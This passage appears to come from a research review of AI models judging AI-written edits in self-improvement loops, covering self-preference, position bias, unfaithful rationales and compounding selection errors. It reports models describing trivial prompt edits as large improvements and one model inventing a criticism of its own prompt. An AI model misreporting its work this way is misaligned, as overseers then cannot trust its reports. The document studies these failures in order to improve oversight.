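These studies compare texts by different authors, but a gate often compares texts by the same author. If the judge reads outputs, the same model has usually written both, so self-preference gives neither an advantage. If it reads prompts, the current prompt is often an earlier edit by the same proposer. Direct self-preference should therefore matter most at the start, when the judge compares the first machine-written edit with a prompt that a person wrote.

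Familiar wording could still affect later rounds. Suppose the shop wants plain two-line replies, but the model tends to write a warm paragraph. An edit that lets the replies become longer and warmer again would make them more familiar to a judge built on the same model. If Wataoka and colleagues are right that judges favour familiar text, the judge would tend to approve the edit.

A gate can add to the bias by labelling each edit with its author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections instead of written text. Without author labels, self-preference disappeared. When quality was equal, labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it.

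Hiding the author seems to reduce bias less for written text. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the judges favoured their own medical answers even without names, and showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. The two studies' results may differ because prose, unlike a selection, carries its author's style. A gate should still leave out labels such as "your revision", since they give no information about quality.

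*S³Gym* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges of their own actions in seven text-based games. At every step, the model chose a move and predicted the reward it would earn. The game calculated the real reward but didn't show it to the model. The paper compares the predicted and real rewards across 116,117 steps by seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

| Game | Model and game agree on whether the step earned a reward | Model predicts a reward but earns none | Model earns a reward it didn't predict |
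|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 49.6% | 36.5% | 13.9% |
| Trust Evolution | 66.5% | 29.1% | 4.4% |
| Minesweeper | 82.0% | 6.2% | 11.8% |
| Nullify | 82.7% | 17.0% | 0.4% |
| Tetris | 84.6% | 15.1% | 0.2% |
| Snake | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Plants vs. Zombies | 88.1% | 3.2% | 8.7% |

The models did worst in a chess task that required them to track many pieces exactly, and in Trust Evolution, where rewards depend on an opponent's hidden strategy. Agreement was high elsewhere partly because many steps earn no reward. In five of the seven games, the models overrated their moves more often than they underrated them. No other model judged the same moves, so this may be ordinary overconfidence rather than a preference for their own moves.

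How well a model judged its own moves in a game had almost no correlation (−0.01) with how much its next test score rose. The models kept their past moves and self-assigned scores, either in full or as a summary, and were tested on a harder version of each game after every three practice episodes. Each test had only three episodes, and such noisy scores could hide a modest link. Unlike a gate's verdicts, the self-assigned scores also weren't used to decide which changes to keep. Shi and colleagues conclude that, to improve, a model must also turn its judgments into usable rules for later play.

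In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained on its own experience. The moves it had rated highly were kept, and the rest were dropped or corrected. Its score in Trust Evolution rose from 0 to as much as 30, but in Plants vs. Zombies it fell from 23 to 6 and stayed there. Possible reasons for the fall include that the model judged its own moves unreliably and that the practice games were easier than the tests.

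### When the old version judges the new one

In some systems, the edits can change the judge itself, as when a model decides whether to accept changes to its own system prompt. The judge may then share the current prompt's faults. For example, if a shop's prompt wrongly gives customers 60 days to return an item, a judge working under that prompt will mark correct refusals of late returns as mistakes and reject the edit that fixes the error.

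Self-preference would also favour the old version, whose replies are closer to what the judge would write. Panickssery and colleagues came close to testing this by comparing summaries from their retrained models with those from the originals. The judges gave the new summaries an average preference of 0.46, where 0.5 would be neutral. The training changed the models' weights and may have made their summaries slightly worse, so this is only weak evidence of a bias towards the old version.

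Knowing that a text is a revision could push the judge the other way. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) had six judges score improved answers, first alone and then with the revision history. With the history, average scores rose by 0.09 to 0.17 points for four judges but fell by 0.24 points for GPT-4o and 0.29 for ChatGPT, although the paper's text says that the judges consistently scored refined answers higher. Most of the averages were between 7 and 8.5.

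The judges also saw the weaker original in the history, so these changes don't isolate the effect of the word "refined". Even a small effect could matter in a gate, because the new prompt is always the revision and the error would favour the same side every time. A team can avoid the risk by showing the judge two unlabelled versions with no history.

### When a different model judges

The methods described earlier differ in how far they separate proposing edits from judging them. PDO used Llama both to write prompts and to judge them, SPO's main experiment used a Claude model to propose and an OpenAI model to judge, and SIFT's judge was a stronger model than the one inside the agent. None of these experiments compared the proposer's judgments with an outside judge's on the same edits.

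A control in Roytburg and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how much an outside judge helps, because the judge reads another model's bad answer instead of its own. For Qwen 2.5 72B on mathematics, this reduced the chance of picking the wrong answer from 54% to about 34%, but in many other cases the chance hardly changed. Using an outside judge removes the effects of a model recognising its own text, but the judge can still make the same mistakes as the proposer.

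Having a different model judge the edits is a weaker safeguard when both models come from the same maker, since Pombal and colleagues found that judges also favoured other models in their own family. Judges may also favour similar models from other makers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of judges that never score their own outputs, cites earlier work in which judges favoured models that behaved like them.

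Medical scores published by Pombal and colleagues suggest that judges from different makers also share errors. They compared each judge with a majority vote of five large models and corrected for the judge's general leniency. They note that Gemma judges overrated the smallest Gemma model. That model overrated itself by nearly 11 points out of 100, and the two larger Gemma judges overrated it by 3 to 4. But two Llama judges and the two smaller Qwen judges also overrated it, by 3 to 5 points. All seven of these judges underrated GPT-5's answers, by 3 to 13 points. The majority vote may itself be wrong, but a bias toward models from the same maker can't explain why judges from Google, Meta and Alibaba erred in the same direction. The larger Qwen judge and the GPT and Claude judges didn't overrate the small Gemma model.

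Pombal and colleagues also tested a panel of five judges from different model families on the instruction-following checks. The panel's majority vote was at least as accurate as its members and showed less self-preference, though some remained. Including accurate judges contributed more to this result than including different families, so a team choosing between a strong judge and a weaker, unrelated one has some reason to choose the strong one.

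Suppose two judges each approve 30% of harmful edits, and the gate requires both to approve. If their errors are unrelated, 9% of harmful edits get through. But if the second judge approves 70% of the harmful edits that the first approves, 21% get through. A team can estimate this overlap from labelled edits by counting how often the second judge is wrong on the edits the first got wrong.

Without labels, it is hard to tell whether judges agree because they are right or because they share an error. For example, if a shop offers only store credit for returned gifts, which is less common than a cash refund, models from every maker may prefer a reply that promises a cash refund. A panel of them could then unanimously approve an edit that produces such replies.

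## Whether the judge's stated reasons can be relied on

Most judges give a reason with their verdict, and a proposer often gives one for its edit. A team without labels may want to use these reasons as a check. If the judge explains sensibly why the new refund prompt is better, its verdict seems safer to accept.

A judge's stated reasons can be relied on only if they are true and describe what decided the verdict. For example, a judge could write that it chose a new reply because the reply states the correct refund deadline. The deadline could be wrong, or it could be right and the judge could still have chosen the reply only because it was presented first.

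### Six models that edited their own prompts

Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models rewrite their own system prompts and decide which rewrites to keep. Each model was its own proposer, judge and gate, and no test had a known right answer. A run started from an empty prompt and repeated these steps:

1. The model reads its current prompt and a note from the version before it.
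2. It drafts a new prompt.
3. It opens test conversations with a copy of itself that runs under the draft, and asks whatever it likes.
4. It writes down what it found.
5. It adopts the draft, abandons it, or declares that no further change would help, which ends the run.

In improvement mode, the model was told to create a better version of itself and decided what "better" meant. In happiness mode, it was told to make itself happier, and in freedom mode it had no goal. Each model completed three runs in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Runs normally stopped after 20 versions, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to version 101.

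| Model | Drafts written | Drafts adopted | Share not adopted | Test conversations per version | Runs the model ended itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88 | 25 | 71.6% | 14.1 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85 | 27 | 68.2% | 18.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 283 | 159 | 43.8% | 5.3 | 2 of 9 |
| Grok-4 | 138 | 113 | 18.1% | 5.0 | 6 of 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 146 | 123 | 15.8% | 2.7 | 4 of 9 |
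| GPT-4o | 252 | 243 | 3.6% | 2.8 | 1 of 9 |

A high share of rejected drafts doesn't show that a model judges well, since it may be rejecting good ones. The share also includes rough drafts that the model went on to revise. But GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts, so the quality of its adopted edits depended almost entirely on the quality of its drafts.

GPT-4o also had little basis for its claims that one version was better than another. In improvement mode, it ran 531 test conversations and never gave two versions the same question in the same round. Opus 4.5 did so 13 times in 122 conversations. Stroganov counted only questions with identical wording, so the models may also have made some comparisons using similar questions.

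### Large claims for small edits

In the long GPT-4o run, the rationale for version 50 described a "remarkable evolution" in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. But the new prompt had the same eight-part structure as version 49, and most changes replaced one adjective or label with another, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". Stroganov reports that this pattern recurred throughout the run.

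Grok-4 made similar claims for even smaller edits. It added "health literacy" to a list in its prompt and called the result "a genuine step forward" towards a more health-conscious assistant. Four versions earlier, it had added "scientific literacy" to the same list, removed a repeated phrase elsewhere, and described the result in the same words. In another run, it added "user well-being" to a list of values and wrote that the assistant was now "genuinely better" at empathetic conversation. Each rationale came with a report on six to ten test conversations.

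Stroganov chose these three examples because they changed the prompt's vocabulary least, so they are extreme cases. Small edits can also have large effects, as Yang and colleagues found with two step-by-step phrases, so the size of Grok's edits doesn't prove that its claims were false. But if a model calls every two-word addition a genuine step forward, that description can't help a gate tell a good edit from a useless one.

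A model can also be wrong about what its prompt contains. In one happiness run, Opus 4.5 asked a copy of itself what it would change in its prompt. The copy answered that the word "sycophancy" appeared several times and might be overemphasised. The word didn't appear at all, and when the tester pointed this out, the copy admitted it had made up the criticism. A text search can catch this kind of error, but it can't check a claim that a prompt is more empathetic.

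### Test results treated as certain

To check whether the models allowed for chance, Stroganov also searched 631 commit rationales, evaluation notes and stopping declarations from improvement mode for language about random variation, repeated tests or the unreliability of a single sample, and read every match. None of the texts treated the model's own test result as possible noise, and no model reported rerunning a test to see whether the result would hold. The search could have missed unusual wording, but the models' behavior is consistent with the finding, since they based each decision on one conversation per test.

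One conversation is weak evidence that an edit helped, because the same prompt produces a different reply each time. Suppose a sentence added to a shop's prompt has no effect. If the judge compares one reply from the new prompt with one from the old, the new reply will look better about half the time. If it tests three equally useless drafts, each against a fresh reply from the old prompt, at least one will look better 87.5% of the time. The judge's stated reasons may then describe the better reply accurately but wrongly credit the edit for it.

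The same problem affects decisions to stop. Opus 4.5 ended one run after 19 test scenarios because it had found no clear failures. A fault that affects one reply in 20 has a 38% chance of not appearing in 19 conversations.

In several runs, Opus 4.5 did express another kind of doubt, writing, "Am I improving things, or rearranging deck chairs?" It also rejected a larger share of its drafts than any other model did. Three runs per combination are too few to show whether the doubts led to the rejections or both came from the same general caution.

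### A blind audit of the adopted edits

To check whether the edits adopted in improvement mode had improved the answers, Stroganov had the models judge them again without knowing which version was which:

1. He took a question that the model had used to test the new version, leaving out questions that mentioned the experiment.
2. The model answered the question once under the old prompt and once under the new one.
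3. The same model, working under the old prompt, picked the answer that served the request better.
4. It judged the pair again in the reverse order, and the swap rule decided the result.

The audit had 76 comparisons covering 58 edits by five models. It left out Gemini 3 Pro, which Google no longer offered.

| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | Verdict flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
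| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Opus 4.5 has the best result, but five of its seven wins come from the first edit of a run, which replaced an empty prompt. Its later edits won two comparisons, lost one and flipped once. Across all five models, the first prompt beat an empty prompt in nine of 16 comparisons.

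The remaining 60 comparisons test edits to an existing prompt, which is the usual situation in a self-improvement loop. The new version won 9, the old version won 11, and 40 verdicts flipped. Every edit had passed the model's own gate, but when the same models judged the answers blind, they showed no overall preference for the versions they had kept.

The audit has no outside standard, so it shows whether a model can detect an improvement in its own answers, not whether the true score rose. A judge working under the old prompt may also favour answers in that prompt's style. To check for this, Stroganov repeated the audit with the same model and no written prompt. The two judges agreed on 51 of the 60 later comparisons, and the judge without a prompt was slightly harsher on the new versions by GPT-5.1 and Grok-4. Bias towards the old prompt's style is therefore unlikely to explain their poor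 results.

GPT-5.1's prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400 by version 20, and the judge often preferred the older version's shorter, more focused answers. Stroganov concludes that the edits made the model worse. The evidence for this is limited. The 11 decisive verdicts split 8–3, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. The audit also capped answers at 800 tokens, while the original runs allowed 8,192, so the cap may have cut off some of the longer answers.

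### What twenty flips in twenty can show

Stroganov takes GPT-4o's 20 flips as a sign that its prompt kept changing while its answers stayed the same, but the result is too one-sided for that to be the only explanation.

According to the paper's appendix, the judge picked an answer each time and never chose the label "indistinguishable" itself. The audit assigned that label whenever the judge's two picks disagreed. If the judge picked at random between two equally good answers, its two picks would agree half the time, and the chance of 20 disagreements in a row would be about one in a million.

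GPT-4o must therefore have been choosing answers by their position. If the two answers in each pair were equally good and its bias towards one position was constant, 20 flips in 20 imply, with 95% confidence, that GPT-4o chose that position at least 92% of the time.

A judge with such a strong position bias can miss real differences. Suppose the new answers are better by enough that an unbiased judge would pick them 73% of the time (a preference of d = 1 in the earlier log-odds model of position bias). If the judge's bias towards one position is b = 4, its verdict will flip on about 95% of these pairs when the answers are swapped, and there is about a one-in-three chance that all 20 will flip. The audit would then give the same result as it did for GPT-4o, even though the edits had improved the answers.

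A control could distinguish between these explanations by having the same judge compare GPT-4o's normal answers with deliberately damaged ones. If the judge's choice still flipped every time the order was swapped, the audit would provide no evidence about the edits. If it picked the normal answers in both orders, the differences between the prompt versions were probably small.

In Soumik's LLMBar test, GPT-4o picked the right answer in most pairs whichever order the two were shown in, so it doesn't always choose by position. That suggests the differences here are small, although the test used other questions and instructions. GPT-4o's edits most likely made no large difference to its answers, but the audit can't rule out small gains or losses.

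Grok-4's result is better evidence that the edits did nothing. Random picks between equally good answers would give about ten flips in 20 and split the other ten evenly. Grok-4 had 12 flips and a 4–4 split. With only eight decisive verdicts, the test could still have missed a modest improvement.

### When the judge's reason reveals its mistake

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running prompt-optimization loops for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. It also presents PROCTOR, a system in which a model reviews each proposed edit but fixed rules can override the model.

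This is a field report by a single author about systems that aren't public. All the models came from one family, and each figure comes from a single run. The ten test suites had between 9 and 100 cases, and most had fewer than 20.

In the code-quality suite, a judge rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. Senior engineers had scored 15 of them, and a model tuned to come within 0.3 points of the engineers on average had scored the other 39. For most of the suite, "agreement with experts" therefore means agreement with another model, as Wahi acknowledges.

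One program in this suite had passwords in its code and silently discarded every error that occurred while it read data. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. The judge had identified the relevant code and roughly what it did but treated a serious fault as a strength, so telling such a judge to read more carefully would probably not help.

In a contract test, an assistant correctly flagged an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal. The judge marked this as a failure because the assistant hadn't flagged a stray semicolon. A human expert who reviewed the verdict disagreed.

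In both cases, the verdict was wrong but the reason was useful, because an engineer or a lawyer could see from it what had gone wrong. A score of 4 or a "fail" with no explanation would have hidden the mistake. A team can benefit from reading rationales even if it doesn't accept them as proof. But the reader has to know the subject, so a loop that runs without people doesn't get this benefit.

PROCTOR uses one model to diagnose the failures and another to write the edit from that diagnosis. The first model is not allowed to suggest any wording. This separation is meant to stop a model from inventing an explanation for a change it had already chosen, but Wahi doesn't test the separation on its own.

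### Asking for reasons before the score

Wahi spent six rounds trying to bring the code-quality judge's scores closer to the reference scores. The number of matches in the table is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Round | Change to the judge's instructions | Exact agreement | Matches out of 54 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original scoring guide | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
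| 3 | Score limits for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score limits for unclosed subscriptions | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

The sixth round kept the wording of the scoring guide and only reversed the order in which the judge wrote its score and reasons. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so the reasons can affect the score only if they come first. Reasons written afterward can only justify the score already given. Models that reason privately before they answer are a partial exception, because they can consider the case before writing either part.

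The increase from 42.6% to 51.9% is a gain of five directories, measured from the worst of the six rounds. The gain over the original instructions is three directories. Even if the sixth round kept every match from the fifth, chance alone would produce a five-to-nothing split in either direction about 6% of the time. A real gain is more plausible because the average error also fell, and repeating an unchanged test typically changed Wahi's results by no more than one case.

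The new order may not help as much elsewhere. Wahi also reports that a judge prompt matched 80% of the scores on the 15 directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% on the full suite. Before adopting reasons-first output, a team should test it on labelled cases not used for tuning.

In Wahi's rounds 2 to 5, four rewrites of the scoring guide didn't help the one judge tested. Wahi concludes that rewriting a scoring guide is a poor way to fix a judge, but these results are too narrow to show that, and Soumik's scoring guide, combined with step-by-step reasoning, did help a different judge.

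### Whether written reasoning drives the verdict

Reasons written before a verdict can influence it, but something else may still decide it. When GPT-4 compared two answers on business etiquette in both orders, it rated whichever came first as more detailed. The answers were the same in both calls, so their level of detail can't explain why the verdict changed.

Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (*Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, 2025) measured how closely models' written reasoning and final answers are related. They gave five small open models questions about people from different social groups. Some questions didn't include enough information to answer, and the correct response was to say so. A model that relied on a stereotype would name a person instead.

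The models wrote out their reasoning along with their answers, and a larger model, Llama 3 70B, labelled each piece of reasoning as biased or unbiased. The correlation between biased reasoning and wrong answers was between about 0.30 and 0.56 for age, nationality and economic status, and below 0.6 for every model and type of bias. The models therefore sometimes gave a biased answer after neutral reasoning, or a fair answer after biased reasoning.

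The true correlation may be stronger than the measured one, because Llama's labels contain errors and the study counted every wrong answer as biased, including ordinary mistakes.

Rajwal and colleagues tested more directly whether reasoning affects answers by inserting reasoning into the prompt and asking the models to answer again. Unbiased reasoning generally made the answers fairer, though it helped less when a different model had written it. Biased reasoning made the answers less fair. So the reasoning does influence the answer, but reading it doesn't reliably show whether the answer is biased.

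Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't consistently reduce bias either. It made some of the five models fairer and others less fair. Roytburg and colleagues also found that reasoning had mixed effects on self-preference.

Rajwal and colleagues tested only small models, none of them acting as a judge, so a team would need to test its own judge by changing the feature that the judge names. Suppose the shop's judge prefers a reply "because it gives the return address". The team can delete the address and ask again. If the judge still prefers that reply, the address wasn't needed for the verdict. If the verdict changes in most such cases, the judge's stated reasons are probably at least partly accurate about how it decides.

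### Whether models can predict their own behaviour

A rationale for a prompt edit is often a prediction about how a model will behave under the new prompt, such as "This sentence will stop the assistant from promising late refunds." A model might seem to have an advantage in making such predictions when it is also the model that will use the prompt.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested models' predictions about their own behavior. In one task, a model answered a question several times under an original prompt and several times under an edited one. In a separate request, the researchers showed the model both prompts and asked whether the edit would change its answer.

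In one case, a short misleading statement was added to a school mathematics problem. GPT-5.5 changed its answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Both models had predicted that their answers wouldn't change.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake on a programming task. Under the original prompt, two of its five programs used an explicit loop. The edited prompt also asked for three variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", and all five programs then used a loop. Opus 4.7 had predicted that it would add the variables and still write no loops. Its explanation was sensible enough that a reader would have had little reason to doubt it.

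These failures are selected examples. To measure overall skill, Zeng and colleagues compared each model with a simple rule that uses only how often the model's answers change. If edits change a model's answer 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but shows no understanding of any particular edit. Current models did better than such rules overall, but their skill was limited and varied by task. Some smaller models scored higher on this measure than several of the strongest ones when predicting whether an edit would change an answer.

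Zeng and colleagues trained three small open models by rewarding accurate predictions about themselves, and all three improved on questions from datasets left out of the training. But the models didn't consistently predict their own behaviour better than other models could. In one comparison, a trained Qwen model predicted Llama's behaviour better than the trained Llama did, while another pair of models showed an advantage for self-prediction.

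There is therefore little reason for a gate to give a model's forecast about itself more weight than an outside model's. This also suggests that the models predict their own behaviour largely from general knowledge of how language models respond, rather than from special access to their own workings.

### Using a judge's account of its own mistakes

An inaccurate self-description could still help someone improve the judge. Zeng and colleagues tested this with judges that rated the verbosity of answers from 0 to 4. The judges began with confusing instructions that mostly described helpfulness. Over several rounds, Claude Opus rewrote the instructions after seeing ten of the judge's ratings alongside the correct ratings. In one condition, Opus also read the judge's account of how it had decided and where it had gone wrong.

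The detailed published results cover one small open model, GPT-OSS-20B, before and after training to predict its own outputs. The figures are mean squared errors on test cases, so lower is better.

| Judge | Opus saw only ratings and correct scores | Opus also read the judge's account |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.427 | 0.813 |
| Model trained to predict its own outputs | 2.800 | 0.613 |

The original judge's self-reports seem to have made the results worse, and the best of the four results came without any self-report. The self-reports were long and changed from round to round, so Opus had no consistent fault to correct.

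The trained judge more often named a simple habit, such as sometimes treating code as extra length. Opus responded with a rule that code blocks aren't padding, and later required the judge to find repeated information before giving a score of 3 or 4. The trained judge's accounts weren't always right. In the first round, it wrote that a score of 4 meant "very concise", which Opus rejected after checking the examples.

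The error of 2.800 shows how a reader can misuse an accurate reason. Without the judge's longer accounts, Opus spent several rounds guessing what the scale measured. It then noticed that the judge, in a one-sentence reason, said 4 meant most verbose. The correct scores used the scale the same way, but Opus thought the judge had misunderstood it. Opus's final instructions told the judge that a higher score does not mean more verbose, the opposite of the instructions in the more successful run.

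These four results come from one rating scale and one random seed, so they can't show how often self-reports help. Zeng and colleagues also ran the experiment on four other scales and with other models. They describe the effects of self-reports as small and dependent on the setting, and no single form of training worked best for every model family.

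## How selection errors build up over repeated rounds

A single wrong verdict usually does little damage, but a loop that runs for 50 rounds can adopt many bad edits. Whether the system improves over those rounds depends on how often the judge errs and how many good edits the proposer can still generate.

### When a useful judge starts to do harm

Suppose a share g of the proposer's drafts would help the system, each by an amount a, and a share h would harm it, each by an amount c. The rest change nothing. The judge accepts helpful drafts at a rate s and harmful ones at a rate f. If the system considers one draft per round, the expected change in its true score per round is

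gsa − hfc.

Suppose each accepted helpful draft improves the system by 1 unit, each accepted harmful draft worsens it by 1 unit, and the judge accepts 70% of helpful drafts and 30% of harmful ones. If 20% of drafts help and 30% harm, the expected change per round is 0.14 − 0.09 = +0.05. If only 10% help and 30% still harm, the expected change is 0.07 − 0.09 = −0.02, so the system gets worse on average with each round even though the judge is as accurate as before.

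Good edits probably become scarce, because a proposer tends to find the obvious ones first. Suppose there are 20 possible improvements, each with a 1% chance of being the next draft until the system adopts it, while 30% of drafts remain harmful. The expected score rises for about 63 rounds, to 1.5 above its starting value. It falls back to the starting value by about round 138 and is 2.9 below it by round 200.

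The system improves only while s/f is greater than hc/(ga). In the example, s/f is 2.3, which is high enough when 20% of drafts help, where the threshold is 1.5, but too low when 10% do, where the threshold is 3. Accepting every draft would lower the score by 0.1 per round in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so using the judge is better than using no judge in both. When only 10% of drafts help, however, stopping the loop is better still, because the score falls even with the judge.

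Harmful edits may also do more damage than helpful ones do good. If harm is weighted by a factor c of 2, the first example changes from +0.05 to −0.04. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) uses this weighting to score edits from a judge's forecasts. The score is the predicted chance that the edit repairs something minus twice the predicted chance that it breaks something.

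Single runs vary widely around these averages. With an expected gain of 0.05 per round, runs gain one point on average after 20 rounds, but nearly one in four is below its starting score. A team therefore learns little about its gate from the gain or loss in a single run.

### Why the winner's score is too high

The optimizer's curse can make a winner look much better than it is. Suppose the shop tests ten prompts, each on 50 separate emails, and all ten have a true pass rate of 60%. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. The highest of the ten scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate, so the winner will score about 71%, 11 points above its true rate.

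| Emails per prompt | Overstatement, best of 10 prompts | Overstatement, best of 100 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 17 points |
| 200 | 5 points | 9 points |
| 800 | 3 points | 4 points |

The last column applies to a loop that runs ten rounds of ten candidates and returns the prompt with the best score from all ten rounds. The overstatement is smaller if all the prompts answer the same emails, because they then share some of the luck.

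Selection errors can add up over repeated rounds to a long record of false progress. Suppose the shop retests the current prompt on new emails each round, finds a pass rate near 60%, and replaces the prompt with a winner whose pass rate appears to be 71%. After five rounds, the recorded gains total more than 50 points, but the true pass rate is still 60%.

Keeping the winner's old score on file causes the opposite problem, because the loop may reject better prompts and stall if that score was lucky. A new prompt with a true rate of 65% is a real improvement, but on 50 emails it will beat a recorded 71% only about one time in five.

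In *Ratchet*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a programming system on the same 40 tasks for 100 rounds. In one condition, the system wrote new skills but never used them, so its performance should not have changed. Its average pass rate over the last ten rounds was only 0.2 points higher than over the first ten. The rate stayed between about 25% and 30%, except that the best round reached 37.5%. Reporting only that round would have made the system appear to have clearly improved.

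Selection still helps when the candidates really differ, but luck exaggerates the gain. If the true rates of the ten prompts vary with a standard deviation of three points, the winner on 50 emails will score about 11.6 points higher than the average prompt but will really be only about 1.8 points better.

A judge adds an error that testing on more emails doesn't reduce. Suppose a prompt's style makes the judge score it too high or too low, with a standard deviation of five points. Picking the highest-scoring of ten equally good prompts will then favour the one whose style the judge overrates most, and its score will be about eight points too high even with a million emails.

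A gate's selection errors can affect later rounds in at least three ways. Bad edits can stay in the system and accumulate, the proposer can adapt to what the judge tends to accept, and an edit can change the model that proposes or judges the next edit. Researchers have observed all three, but mostly in systems that also used tests or labels, so any account of a loop run by a judge alone is partly inference.

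### Bad edits that stay

A system can also remove edits after adopting them. If it removes a share r of the harmful edits it adopts, the expected change per round becomes gsa − hfc(1 − r). In the example with few good edits left, removing about 22% of the adopted harmful edits stops the decline, and removing half of them turns the loss of 0.02 per round into a gain of 0.025.

The system in *Ratchet* is built around such removals. It keeps a library of skills, which here are short written guides to a kind of programming problem:

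1. For each task, a model picks one skill from the library or none, and then writes a program.
2. Tests decide whether the program works.
3. When a program fails, a model acting as critic labels the kind of failure and states whether the skill helped or hurt.
4. When at least three failures share a pattern, the model writes a new skill about it.
5. The system retires any skill that does badly over at least 100 uses. If the library already holds 50 skills, it drops the worst to make room for a new one.

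The system scores each skill by its passes minus its failures, divided by its uses. It retires a skill when this score falls to −0.10 or lower, which means a pass rate of 45% or less. *Library Drift*, the shorter paper on the same system by Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), reports that a typical run ended with 50 skills in use and 89 removed, so the system discarded nearly two-thirds of the skills it had adopted.

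Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that, under these rules, the expected pass rate can't fall more than a fixed margin below the rate without any skills. With their settings, the margin is 35 percentage points: 10 for the retirement threshold, 20 for error in estimating each skill's effect, and 5 for the chance that some estimates are even further off. In their experiment, the model passed only 26% of the held-out tasks without skills, so the guaranteed minimum is below zero.

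The proof also assumes that the measured score is an unbiased estimate of what each skill adds, but net success also depends on how hard the tasks are. A skill that raises the pass rate on hard tasks from 26% to 40% has a net success of −0.20, so the system retires it. A skill that lowers the pass rate on easy tasks from 90% to 60% has a net success of +0.20, so the system keeps it.

Comparing runs with and without the skill avoids this mistake but can lead to another. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, examined a rule that retires a skill when it barely changes the score. This happens when the model no longer needs the skill, but also when the model fails the task with or without it, in which case the skill may need repair or a fairer test. Across four models, with one task per skill, the rule retired more than half of the skills in this second group. Repeating the same task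 doesn't help tell the two groups apart, because the true gain is zero in both.

These removals did not measurably reduce performance on a separate benchmark. Mean reward changed by less than one point, whereas deleting every skill lowered it by 19 points. A shop that prunes its prompt could face the same ambiguity. Removing a sentence about damaged parcels may leave the test score unchanged only because the test emails about parcels are too hard.

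### When the judge can't see failures

In *Ratchet*, tests decide whether each attempt passes. In *The Blind Curator*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied how retirement changes when an error-prone judge decides instead. They added errors to an exact grader so that they could attribute changes in the library to those errors. Their main tests used report writing, with programming as a check.

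The system could still retire skills that performed poorly when the judge made errors in both directions, passing some bad work and failing some good work. But if the judge erred only by passing bad work, then above a certain error rate the system stopped retiring skills for poor results, and more data didn't help.

The retirement rule from *Ratchet* illustrates why. The table shows the net success the system would record for three bad skills. These are worked examples, not results from the study.

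| True pass rate with the skill | Exact grader | Judge wrong 20% of the time in both directions | Judge passes 30% of failures | Judge passes 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | −0.60 | −0.40 | 0.00 |
| 20% | −0.60 | −0.36 | −0.12 | +0.20 |
| 40% | −0.20 | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.40 |

The system retires a skill when its score is −0.10 or lower. Errors in both directions pull every score towards zero, but the system still retires all three skills. If the judge passes 30% of failures, the system keeps the third skill. Once the judge passes more than 45% of failures, the system retires nothing, so at 50% it keeps all three skills, including one that never works. More trials make the scores more precise but don't correct the judge's errors.

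In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this breakdown occurred in every domain and at every failure rate tested, except with graders that almost never passed bad work, such as a good test suite. Despite the breakdown, the limit on the library's size forced some skills out, so the library kept changing and could look well managed.

The quality of the system's work fell only when the false passes also left too few recorded failures for the system to write new skills from. In the other cases, quality held steady and no overall score showed that retirement had stopped. The study therefore gives good evidence that a lenient judge can stop bad edits from being removed, but weaker evidence that the system's work then gets worse. Because the researchers chose the error rates, the experiment doesn't show how many real judges are lenient enough to cause this. They suggest testing a judge before deployment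 by giving it work with known defects.

Evidence that libraries get worse simply by growing is also limited. *Library Drift* describes how, as skills accumulate, near-duplicates and outdated skills could crowd out useful ones, and a misleading skill could make the model fail without any visible error. But none of the paper's eight variations turned off skill retirement. One doubled the size limit to 100 skills, and the average gain hardly changed, although results varied more across the three runs.

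The unsuccessful variation retired skills too soon. It waited for 20 uses instead of 100, then retired any skill whose net success was zero or below. Its library shrank to two skills, and its pass rate ended 1.9 points lower than it began. Zhang and colleagues call this active harm, but the drop is equivalent to less than one of the 40 test tasks. More clearly, the system lost nearly all the benefit of its skills by acting on too little evidence.

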